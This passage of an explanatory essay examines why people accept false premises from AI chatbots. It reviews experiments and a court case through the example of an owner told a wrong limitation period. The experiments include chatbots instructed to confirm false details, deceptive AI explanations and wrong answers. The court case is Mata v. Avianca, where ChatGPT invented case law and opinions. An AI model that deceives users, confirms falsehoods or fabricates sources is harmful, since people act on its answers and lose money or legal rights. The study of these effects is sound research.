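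Her friend the lawyer is reading on a phone between meetings. Gilbert would expect the distraction to leave her with a false belief, while Richter and colleagues would expect her knowledge to protect her. The Moses experiments suggest that this protection is unreliable in places, since a quick check can miss a substitute that is close to the truth. Routine checking works best against premises that almost nobody would have believed anyway, such as the theft of sunlight from solar panels.

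### Chatbots that questioned witnesses

Loftus has since helped to repeat her experiment with a chatbot. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

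One group filled in a written survey, and another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot that gave no feedback. A third group used a chatbot based on GPT-4, which commented on each answer. A control group got no questions at this stage. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale whether they had seen various things, and the researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on a false detail. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered.

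| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The experiment is a fairly pure test of false premises because its questions presupposed the false details and it measured whether people accepted them. The 36.4% is the share of false details accepted (an average of 1.82 out of five), though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users.

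The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so there is no sign that a chat window by itself makes people more suggestible. The GPT-4 chatbot differed from both. The researchers had told it to confirm answers that agreed with the false detail, and often to elaborate. When a participant said yes to the camera question, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct and the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle.

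Chan and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, but the chatbot partly did the opposite. When one participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo (none had), the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. A sycophantic model would have agreed with the participant's doubt. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a supposed police system insists on a falsehood, which commercial assistants are not instructed to do.

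The main result also weakened over time. The GPT-4 group initially had over three times as many false memories as the control group, but after a week the ratio was 1.8, because the control group had formed more false memories while the GPT-4 group stayed level. The gap between the GPT-4 chatbot and the survey roughly halved, from about 15 percentage points to about 8. The GPT-4 group did remain more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

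Trust in the AI did not clearly predict who was misled. People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. The study tested 17 predictors at once on a small sample, so these two results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The experiment had no human interviewer giving the same false feedback, so it can't show that people trust a machine more than a person. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a social robot's incorrect information affected memory about as much as a human's did. Based on the experiment and two other studies, MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, says AI has an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory." Supporting that claim would require a comparison with people, which none of the three studies includes.

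Chatbots can also help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot later remembered an event in more detail and more accurately than people who gave no first account. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* describes a test in which 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and then answered questions written by ChatGPT or by a person. The children gave less false information to ChatGPT's questions overall, but mainly because it asked fewer, and there was no difference per question. The content of the questions seems to matter more than whether a person or a chatbot asks them.

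### False details in a conversation about an article

A follow-up by much of the same team is closer to the owner's situation, since she is reading text rather than recalling a robbery. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an AI-generated summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The summaries and chatbots were either honest or misleading. Everyone then answered questions about whether various points, five of them false, had been in the original article.

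People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. An anonymous blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, reports false memories at 2.92 times the control group's level, though its description of the study design differs in places from other reports.

The blog post also reproduces one of the chatbot's messages from a discussion of shoplifting in Britain. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were really a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. The participant could answer without mentioning the grants, leaving the rumour unchallenged. This is accommodation much as Lewis described it, although the word "rumours" gave an attentive reader some warning.

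The misleading summary matters more for people who simply read what a model writes, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. The abstract states that the summary increased false memories. But according to Hedrih's (2026) article on the psychology news site PsyPost, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so this result doesn't show that summaries are safe.

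The questions also tested whether participants remembered where a claim came from, not whether they treated it as true, which counterfactual bias requires. A participant could wrongly recall that the article had mentioned surveillance and still think the claim absurd, or believe the claim while remembering that it came from the chatbot.

### Which features of generated text should matter

Each mechanism suggests a feature of AI-generated text that should make a false premise easier to accept, but researchers have tested most of these features only in other material.

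| Mechanism | Feature that should strengthen it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Premises in "because" clauses or in phrases like "your six-year period" | Baker and Wagner varied the clause, in ordinary sentences |
| Moses illusion | Errors that are close to the truth | Van Oostendorp and de Mul varied closeness, in ordinary statements |
| Leading questions | Questions and feedback that repeat a false detail | Chan and colleagues, with a chatbot told to do so |
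| Truth default | No apparent motive to lie and no visible contradiction | Clare and Levine, with messages between people |
| Fluency | Smooth, confident prose | Reber and Schwarz, with the colour of the print |
| Repetition | A figure that recurs in the answer, its summary and later turns | Fazio and colleagues with general knowledge, Mitchell and Zaragoza with a film |

Models tend to produce likely text, so their mistakes should be plausible and close to the correct answer. This gives us reason to expect more Moses-type errors from a model than from a careless typist, but the prediction needs to be tested on real model errors.

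The case that smooth prose makes readers accept a premise is weaker than it looks. Reber and Schwarz varied how easy the print was to see, so applying their result to well-organised paragraphs is a further inference. A simpler problem, which Blanchard and colleagues point out, is that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A person who is guessing at a limitation period may hesitate or write "I think". If the model's wording is the same whether the figure is right or wrong, the owner loses a clue she would often get from a person.

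A printed leaflet could have most of the features in the table, but it could not respond to her. If she writes "so I have six years, then", a chatbot can reply that she is right and explain why the six years matter to her plans. Of all the features, this kind of confirmation has the most direct support from experiments with AI, although the chatbot tested had been instructed to give it.

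## How a false premise shapes the conclusion

The owner checks the assistant's date by counting forward six years from March 2024, and she also gets March 2030. The answer now feels verified, so she turns down a low settlement offer, puts the date in her diary and postpones calling a lawyer.

Her count does justify a little more confidence. Suppose she first thought the six-year figure was 90% likely to be right and her addition 95% likely. The chance that both were right was then 85.5%. Confirming the addition raises it to 90%, but recounting can't raise it further because it gives her no evidence about the law. If she ends up 99% sure, nine of those percentage points have no basis.

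Her diary entry reads "last day to sue, March 2030" and leaves out the premise that the limitation period is six years. When she later decides to negotiate until 2028, she reasons from the entry, which gives her no reason to look up the limitation period.

### Eight premises at 95% each

Most advice depends on several facts. Suppose the assistant recommends that a user negotiate with her customer until 2028 and then sue in her local court. This works only if the limitation period is six years and runs from the date of the breach, the law where she lives governs the contract, and the contract sets no shorter deadline. The customer must also still be able to pay in 2028, her emails must prove the breach, the local court must accept a claim the size of hers, and she must not lose any rights by negotiating.

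If each of these eight premises independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Roughly a third of such recommendations would therefore contain at least one false premise, even though each premise looks safe by itself. For all eight to have a 95% chance of being true together, each would need a chance of about 99.4%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a single outdated web page may cause several errors at once. The chance that all eight premises are true lies between 60%, if no two are ever false at the same time, and 95%, if they are always either all true or all false.

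The calculation also applies only when the conclusion needs every premise. If the assistant had offered eight separate reasons, each enough to justify suing, one false reason would do little harm. A long explanation can look well supported in both cases, so it helps to ask whether the advice would still hold if any one point were false. The owner could correct a mistake about the local court by filing elsewhere, but she could lose her claim because of a mistake about the limitation period.

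If all eight premises are equally doubtful, confirming one raises the chance that they are all true only from 66% to 70%. But premises are rarely equally doubtful. If seven were 99% likely and one was 70% likely, the overall chance would be about 65%, and confirming the weak one would raise it to 93%. The weak premise is hard to find, though, because the assistant may state all eight with the same confidence.

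### Reasons for a wrong verdict

An explanation can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the conclusion, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people in the US to judge 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". The other also saw a reason, which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written by completing "This is false because...". Both groups received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, which called true headlines false and false ones true.

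The study tested wrong answers, with or without reasons. The table shows the average ratings implied by its statistical model.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Most of the effect came from the verdict. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.0, compared with an honest verdict. Adding an explanation moved each rating about a quarter of a point further. Together, the verdict and explanation led people to rate false headlines slightly above true ones, although both averages stayed below the midpoint of 3. The typical participant became unsure about the false headlines but did not firmly believe them.

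Another 610 people judged trivia statements. The deceptive verdicts affected them even more, but the explanations had no reliable additional effect. It is therefore unclear how far the result for headlines extends to isolated facts like a limitation period.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty or emotional content may be why. A simpler possible reason is that people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. Someone who rates a false headline 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move only half a point when an honest explanation confirms that it is false, but 3.5 points in the other direction.

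People who scored higher on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not reliably better at withstanding the deceptive feedback. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a verdict without an explanation, but trust did not increase the additional effect of an explanation. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after a deceptive explanation. The study didn't test their knowledge, so this may reflect overconfidence.

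### Why valid reasoning gives no protection

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations into logically valid ones, whose truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, and invalid ones.

In the experiment, any valid explanation that supported a wrong verdict must have had at least one false premise, because a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. The experimenters measured participants' belief in the headline but did not ask whether they accepted the false premise on which the argument depended.

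When the explanation was valid, deceptive feedback raised belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points compared with honest feedback. When the explanation was invalid, the increase was about 0.6 points. The paper's discussion describes invalid explanations for false headlines as having no effect, which is too strong. The 0.6 increase is close to the 0.7 produced by a deceptive verdict with no explanation, so a safer conclusion is that an invalid explanation added little or nothing to the verdict's effect.

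Whether an explanation was logically valid made no reliable difference for true headlines or for trivia, so this result is weaker than the main one. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the project, describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline, so participants may have noticed the irrelevance rather than a logical error. An irrelevant reason is easier to spot than a subtle gap in a relevant one.

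Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help them resist deceptive explanations. It should help them reject invalid arguments, but a reader who checks only for faulty inferences will still accept valid arguments with false premises. As she gets better at rejecting faulty inferences, false premises will account for a larger share of her remaining mistakes.

An invented example from the same paper shows how hard such a premise can be to spot. Someone asks an AI assistant whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant replies that production relies on lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography, which give off carbon monoxide and so make climate change worse. Vaccine makers do use both processes, so a reader who looked them up would find that part of the answer confirmed. But she would need to check the claim about emissions,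 for which there is no good evidence.

Similarly, the owner could confirm from her own files that the breach happened in March 2024, but she still wouldn't know the limitation period.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Before she asked the assistant, the owner would have said that she did not know how long she had. That answer would have been useful because it would have given her a reason to ask someone who knew. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having an AI available affects whether people give this answer.

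In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose small visual details that people rarely describe online, so the model nearly always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a near-repeat, which used wrong answers saved from the first experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the rates were 35% and 1% when no money was at stake.

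The third experiment also measured confidence. Participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 30 out of 100, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Participants with AI answered 10% correctly, but their average confidence was 76.

Accuracy fell while confidence rose. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. The group with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. The Tom's Guide article *I put ChatGPT to the test after a new study*, which seems to describe this research, said that accuracy "stagnated" and credited Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but the paper's three authors work at universities in Paris, Rome and Milan.

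Small payments helped somewhat. When participants in the third experiment gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Participants without AI reached 33% under the same rules. Even with the payments, people with AI still rarely answered "I don't know", doing so on 2% of the questions. In the next experiment, which reminded participants of the payments at every question, people with AI gave that answer on 8% of the questions and people without AI on 41%.

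Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no way of knowing that. If their usual chatbot is mostly right, it was reasonable to follow this one, even though the experimenters had made its advice unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct, in which case answering more questions would be an improvement.

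These experiments tested wrong answers rather than false premises, since participants asked for a fact and reported it without drawing any conclusion from it. They are still relevant to the owner because participants so easily gave an available figure instead of admitting they didn't know. She never asked about the period itself, so she may not even remember being unsure of it.

People who already have an answer behave differently. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants began the final questions with an average confidence of 95%, and an assistant then argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded them 29% of the time, and their average confidence fell to 81%. An assistant that could hold a conversation succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for one that gave a fixed hint. This study also tested wrong answers. Its results suggest that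 prior confidence offers considerable protection, which the owner lacks. They also suggest that she might be more at risk if she discusses the six years with the assistant than if she reads about them once.

### After a correction

Suppose the owner finds out in time that the period is not six years. She may still reason from the six-year figure because of the continued influence effect. Unlike the film experiments, research on this effect tests false premises, because it measures the conclusions people draw from a false fact.

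In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a series of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message said that the closet had actually been empty. Some students read this correction immediately, and others only near the end. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Everyone then summarised the messages and answered questions, ten of which required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. The table gives averages per student.

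| Group | Answers that fitted careless storage | Mentions of the paint or cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Late correction | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| No false report | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All of the students who read the correction late recalled it, as did 91% of those who read it immediately. Excluding the few who did not recall it did not change the pattern. The students could report that the closet was empty and still answer other questions as if it had contained paint.

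People seem to go back to the false fact and draw new conclusions from it after they have learned that it is false. If the only problem were that they failed to trace all the conclusions they had drawn before the correction, an immediate correction should have worked better, because it left little time for conclusions to form. It worked no better, and *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports the same result in two further experiments.

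Readers find the paint and cylinders useful because they explain the rest of the story. Later messages described explosions, toxic fumes and an unusually intense fire, all of which careless storage would explain and an empty closet would not. A retraction that offers no other cause leaves these events unexplained, so readers are likely to fall back on the only explanation they have read. This would also explain why a correction works better when it supplies another cause. In a later experiment in the 1994 article, Johnson and Seifert found that the false fact had less influence when an alternative explained the events in its place.

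The effect has held up in later work, though its cause is somewhat uncertain. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers and found the same effect. They also discuss experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group never read the false report but did read a correction that named the paint and cylinders. This group mentioned the materials as often as people who had read the false report first. The correction may have worked fully in both groups, or naming the materials may have been enough to put them in people's minds. Johnson and Seifert had raised the second possibility in 1992.

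After a bare retraction, such as "the limitation period is not six years", the owner still needs a deadline, and the only one she has is the March 2030 date in her diary. "The period is three years, so you must file by March 2027" gives her a new date and a figure from which to rework her plan to negotiate until 2028. Applying the result to her is an inference, because the warehouse experiments concerned the cause of an event and a limitation period doesn't cause anything. But the limitation period plays a similar role in her reasoning, since the rest of her plan depends on having some figure for it.

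Once she has the right figure, she can easily correct the diary, but she also has to find the decisions she based on the wrong figure. She may not connect the correction with the settlement offer she refused or with her decision to put off calling a lawyer.

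## When readers check and when they do not

To avoid these losses, the owner would have had to suspect that the six-year limitation period might be wrong, check it against another source before she turned down the settlement offer, and change her plans when the source disagreed. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism, verification and reliance because a person can get one of these steps right and still fail at another. She might doubt the figure but be too busy to look it up. She might look it up but find a page about another country's law and be wrongly reassured. Or she might distrust chatbots so much that she ignores the answer without finding out what was wrong with it.

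Most research records only whether people end up relying on an answer. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which cover reliance. Six also cover verification and two also cover skepticism, but none covers all three. This makes it hard to say why people follow a false answer. They may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked and missed the error. A warning might help someone who never doubted the answer but would do little for someone who checked in the wrong place.

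Readers may become skeptical because of something in the answer, such as a contradiction with what they already know. They may also have learned that chatbots often get certain types of claim wrong, such as citations or legal deadlines. Nothing in the sentence about six years looks odd, so the owner is most likely to doubt it if she recognises it as a risky type of claim. But none of the studies in the review compared how people treat different types of claim, so it is unclear how often the type of claim makes readers skeptical.

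### A rule for checking

Checking takes time and sometimes money, so it isn't always worth doing. A simple rule is to check a premise if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the premise is false, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from acting on the false premise, and c is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Say the owner's claim is worth $10,000, and a short call to a lawyer would cost $50 and catch a wrong limitation period 80% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that the assistant's figure is wrong, the call prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400, so she should make it. If she believes the chance is only 0.1%, she expects the call to save her $8, so she doesn't make it. She has applied the rule correctly both times. But if the true chance is 5%, her mistaken belief costs her $350 on average,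 which is the $400 she could have saved minus the price of the call.

The call breaks even when p is 0.625%, or one in 160, so the owner can have good reason to call even if she thinks the assistant is very reliable. The call is worth making if a chatbot gets such figures wrong once in 100 times but not if it does so once in 1,000, and few people can tell those rates apart by feel. If people presume that what they are told is true, as truth-default theory holds, she may not estimate p at all.

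People can misjudge d as well. Suppose the owner asks the same assistant, "Are you sure it is six years?", a question that would expose a wrong figure one time in ten. If the assistant confirms the six years, the chance that the figure is wrong falls only from 5% to about 4.5%. Calling the lawyer would still prevent an average loss of more than $360. Asking the assistant takes almost no effort and does no harm by itself, but it could lose her money if the reply persuades her that she no longer needs to call.

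How much a reader loses by accepting a wrong filing deadline depends on what she plans to do. If she intends to sue next week, the error does her no harm and she can leave the deadline unchecked. Designers mostly try to make checking quicker, for example with source links or highlighting.

### Overriding a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people override an AI's wrong answer. Their three experiments, together with a small online repeat of the first, had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each participant tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

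Participants with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. The model followed hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as many questions as they liked, or ignore it.

In the first experiment, participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the AI was faulty, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, the figure was 73.2%. Press reports have quoted both figures, but these are shares of puzzles, not of people, and they leave out the puzzles where participants never opened the chat. If we count those too, participants in the first experiment followed a faulty answer on about two in five of the puzzles where the AI would have given one.

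These figures also overstate how many errors the AI caused, because the AI gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own. Participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the available AI was faulty. If the AI affected only those who opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but much smaller than one might infer from the 80% figure.

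Shaw and Nave count every case of following a faulty answer as cognitive surrender, but their measure can't show how much a participant thought. Someone might work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrive at 10 cents, and then see the chatbot give the same answer. Shaw and Nave would count this as surrender, even though she didn't let the AI think for her.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with unlimited time, but they followed faulty answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). At least in this task, lack of time does not seem to be the main reason people follow faulty answers.

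Incentives and feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the AI's faulty answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

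The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved. The columns for correct and faulty AI include puzzles where participants did not open the chat.

| Group | No AI | Correct AI available | Faulty AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

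Even with incentives and feedback, participants still followed more than half of the faulty answers, and they did much worse with a faulty AI than with none. In the checking rule, the payments raised L, and the feedback probably raised participants' estimates of p by revealing some of the AI's mistakes. The experiment always combined the two, so we can't tell which mattered more. Feedback would be harder to reproduce in everyday life. The owner might not learn that the six years were wrong until she tried to file, which would be too late.

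All three experiments tested wrong answers to reasoning puzzles, not false factual premises. A participant can expose the 10-cent answer by adding up the prices in the puzzle, but the owner could not discover that the law allows three years rather than six just by thinking about it. Shaw and Nave also told online participants not to use outside help, so the experiments tested whether people would think again, not whether they would check another source. People might do worse with false premises, since thought alone would not help, or better, since they may be more willing to look up a fact than to work through a puzzle.

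### Is it reasonable to trust a system that is usually right?

These participants may have been behaving sensibly. People defer to doctors, maps and calculators, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of having them. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring may be the best policy when a system performs better than the person.

Their data support the objection more than the term "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong about half the time, yet participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it. Someone who copied every AI answer would have got about half right, slightly better than the average person working alone. Outside the experiment, chatbots usually have no hidden instructions to give wrong answers, so following them would normally work better.

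The advantage disappeared when incentives and feedback gave participants a reason to try harder. They solved 63.3% of the puzzles when AI was available and 64.2% when it was not. Whether it makes sense to defer to a system therefore depends partly on how well the person could do without it. The owner can't work out a limitation period by herself, so it is reasonable for her to rely on an outside source. Her mistake is relying on only one for a figure that decides whether she can sue.

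The increase in participants' confidence is harder to justify. In the first experiment, access to AI raised their average confidence by 12 points, from 65% to 77%, but raised their accuracy by only five points. Participants who happened to get more faulty answers were not reliably less confident. Without feedback, they had little way of knowing how many answers were faulty, but that was also a reason not to become so confident.

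By the checking rule, the objection holds when little is at stake. If the owner is choosing between two notebooks and could lose at most $5 by choosing badly, a $50 check isn't worth it however often the assistant is wrong. For her $10,000 claim, the assistant would have to be right about limitation periods roughly 99.4% of the time before she could sensibly skip the call. Knowing that it is "usually right" doesn't settle the matter, because that could mean 95%, where she should call, or 99.9%, where she need not.

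She also needs evidence that the assistant is reliable on the kind of question she is asking. It may have written hundreds of good emails for her, but she can learn little from them about how often it gets limitation periods wrong. She never checked its earlier legal claims, so she may remember them as correct only because no problem has come to light yet.

### Who checks when a web search is available

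In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) examined how many chatbot users check the answers they get. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers were correct and three were wrong. Participants could continue the conversation with the chatbot, click a button for a Google search or visit any other site. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

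The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked which country had the most forest per person, the chatbot sometimes named French Guiana, which has more than any country but is a French territory. The correct answer at the time was Suriname.

People differed sharply in how often they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for every question, 63 never visited one, and 54 did so for only some questions. In the statistical model, visits to these sites depended almost entirely on the person, and whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference.

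This doesn't fit well with how participants described themselves. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, the researchers classed 115 people's answers as checking under certain conditions, about twice the 54 people whose checking actually varied. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because some people may have checked with another AI tool instead of a website. Still, the gap suggests that many people who say they check when an answer seems doubtful either check nearly everything or nearly nothing.

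Yazan and colleagues found that trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of visits to other sites. People who reported more trust were less likely to visit them and more likely to send the chatbot another message, so they tended to seek reassurance from the source that might have been wrong. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people with more trust in AI followed more faulty answers. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause. Some participants may have reported low trust because their searches had exposed the chatbot's errors.

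Higher trust was associated with lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but with higher accuracy when it was right. Some participants rejected correct answers because they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, a mistake that researchers call underreliance. The study may exaggerate this mistake because participants rated the difficulty only after answering, when a misleading search result could already have made them doubt the chatbot's answer.

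Visiting more non-AI websites did not make participants more accurate. One explanation is that the researchers had picked each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. Many participants tried to verify the answer and failed, as Blanchard and colleagues warn can happen, which means d in the checking rule was low.

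Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. The simple rule leaves out the possibility that a search will strengthen a false belief, because it assumes that a failed check wastes only time and effort. If the owner finds an old blog post that also gives six years, she will be more confident in the March 2030 date than if she had never looked.

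Participants who said they were familiar with chatbot terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they did not visit more sites to check its answers. They may have been better at judging what they found.

Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same participant was not more accurate on questions where she consulted more AI pages than usual. The people who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. Yazan and colleagues suggest a second AI as an efficient way to verify an answer, but their data don't show that it works, and a second AI that has learned from the same outdated page could repeat the error.

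The chatbot's tone had a smaller effect. Half of the participants got a warm version, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with wrong answers more often than people who got the neutral version, but they did not check less, and tone had no reliable effect on accuracy. Only seven people mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions.

Five of the six questions tested wrong answers. The sixth had a false premise, asking which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, when none had. The chatbot answered BlackRock, so a participant who chose BlackRock accepted both the premise and the chatbot's answer. But the options included "None", which gave participants a hint the owner didn't have that the premise might be false.

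Participants in this study probably checked more than people do in everyday use. Every page had a search button, and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned that they had to install an extension to track their browsing. Those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which sites they visited. The 63 participants who still never opened a non-AI website are therefore more informative than the 82 who always did.

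### Signs of overreliance during a task

Page visits show whether someone looked elsewhere, but not how they used the answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how people used answers in more detail. They asked 77 people, mostly young adults from two universities, to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They had inserted plausible misinformation into the chatbot's answers.

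Each task allowed a different kind of check. In the quiz, participants ranked survival equipment by importance and could use common sense. In the summary task, they could compare the summary with the article, and in the trip-planning task, they could look up travel details online. The owner is most like the trip planner, because neither can judge the claim from general knowledge or from text in front of them.

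Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to log clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of at least three seconds. They grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with how much misinformation had got into, or influenced, each participant's final work. They found five patterns. People who relied less on false material read the task carefully at the start, worked more independently once they had verified an answer, and edited what they pasted. Those who relied more on false material skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers.

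Some people with high overreliance asked the chatbot follow-up questions about an answer they doubted, then accepted it without checking it elsewhere. Their final work alone would not distinguish them from people who had noticed nothing. The difference matters for anyone trying to help them, because they already doubted the answer and needed a better source to check it against.

The patterns are correlations, and one of them is partly a result of how it was measured. Participants who copied a whole section containing misinformation put that misinformation into their final work, whether or not they believed it. Repeated visits to the chatbot might be a sign that someone found the task hard, rather than a cause of her mistakes. The study also encouraged participants to rely on the chatbot. The researchers told them to use it and set time limits that made the tasks difficult to finish without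 it, which left less time for checking.

The study mixes wrong answers, such as a bad ranking of survival equipment, with false premises. A false detail in a trip plan can be a premise if, for example, a traveller believes that a museum opens on Mondays and plans the day around visiting it. But someone can also paste that detail into an itinerary without concluding anything from it, and the overall measure does not distinguish between these two cases.

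## Evidence from law, medicine, search and shopping

A participant who follows a false answer in an experiment usually loses a few cents at most, whereas a lawyer can lose a client's case and a patient can go without treatment for a serious illness. Evidence from these settings is closer to everyday use but harder to interpret, because records of real decisions rarely show who doubted a statement, who checked it and who passed it on without checking.

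### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers in the United States often argue from precedent, saying that a court should decide a dispute the way an earlier court decided a similar one. If the earlier decision does not exist, the argument has a false premise, and rereading the argument will not reveal it.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. The plaintiff's lawyers said their research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT to find support for the injury claim. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists at least six nonexistent decisions that their filing relied on. When the airline's lawyers and the court objected, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.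 In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to every judge named on an invented opinion.

The lawyers could have found the error by searching for the case names in a full legal database. Such a search takes little effort and almost always exposes an invented case, so by the checking rule they should have done it even if they thought ChatGPT was very reliable. But nothing they already knew would have prompted them to search. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who maintains the database of AI hallucination cases, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows all past cases. A lawyer who reads an unfamiliar case name is therefore in much the same position as the firm's owner when she reads "six years".

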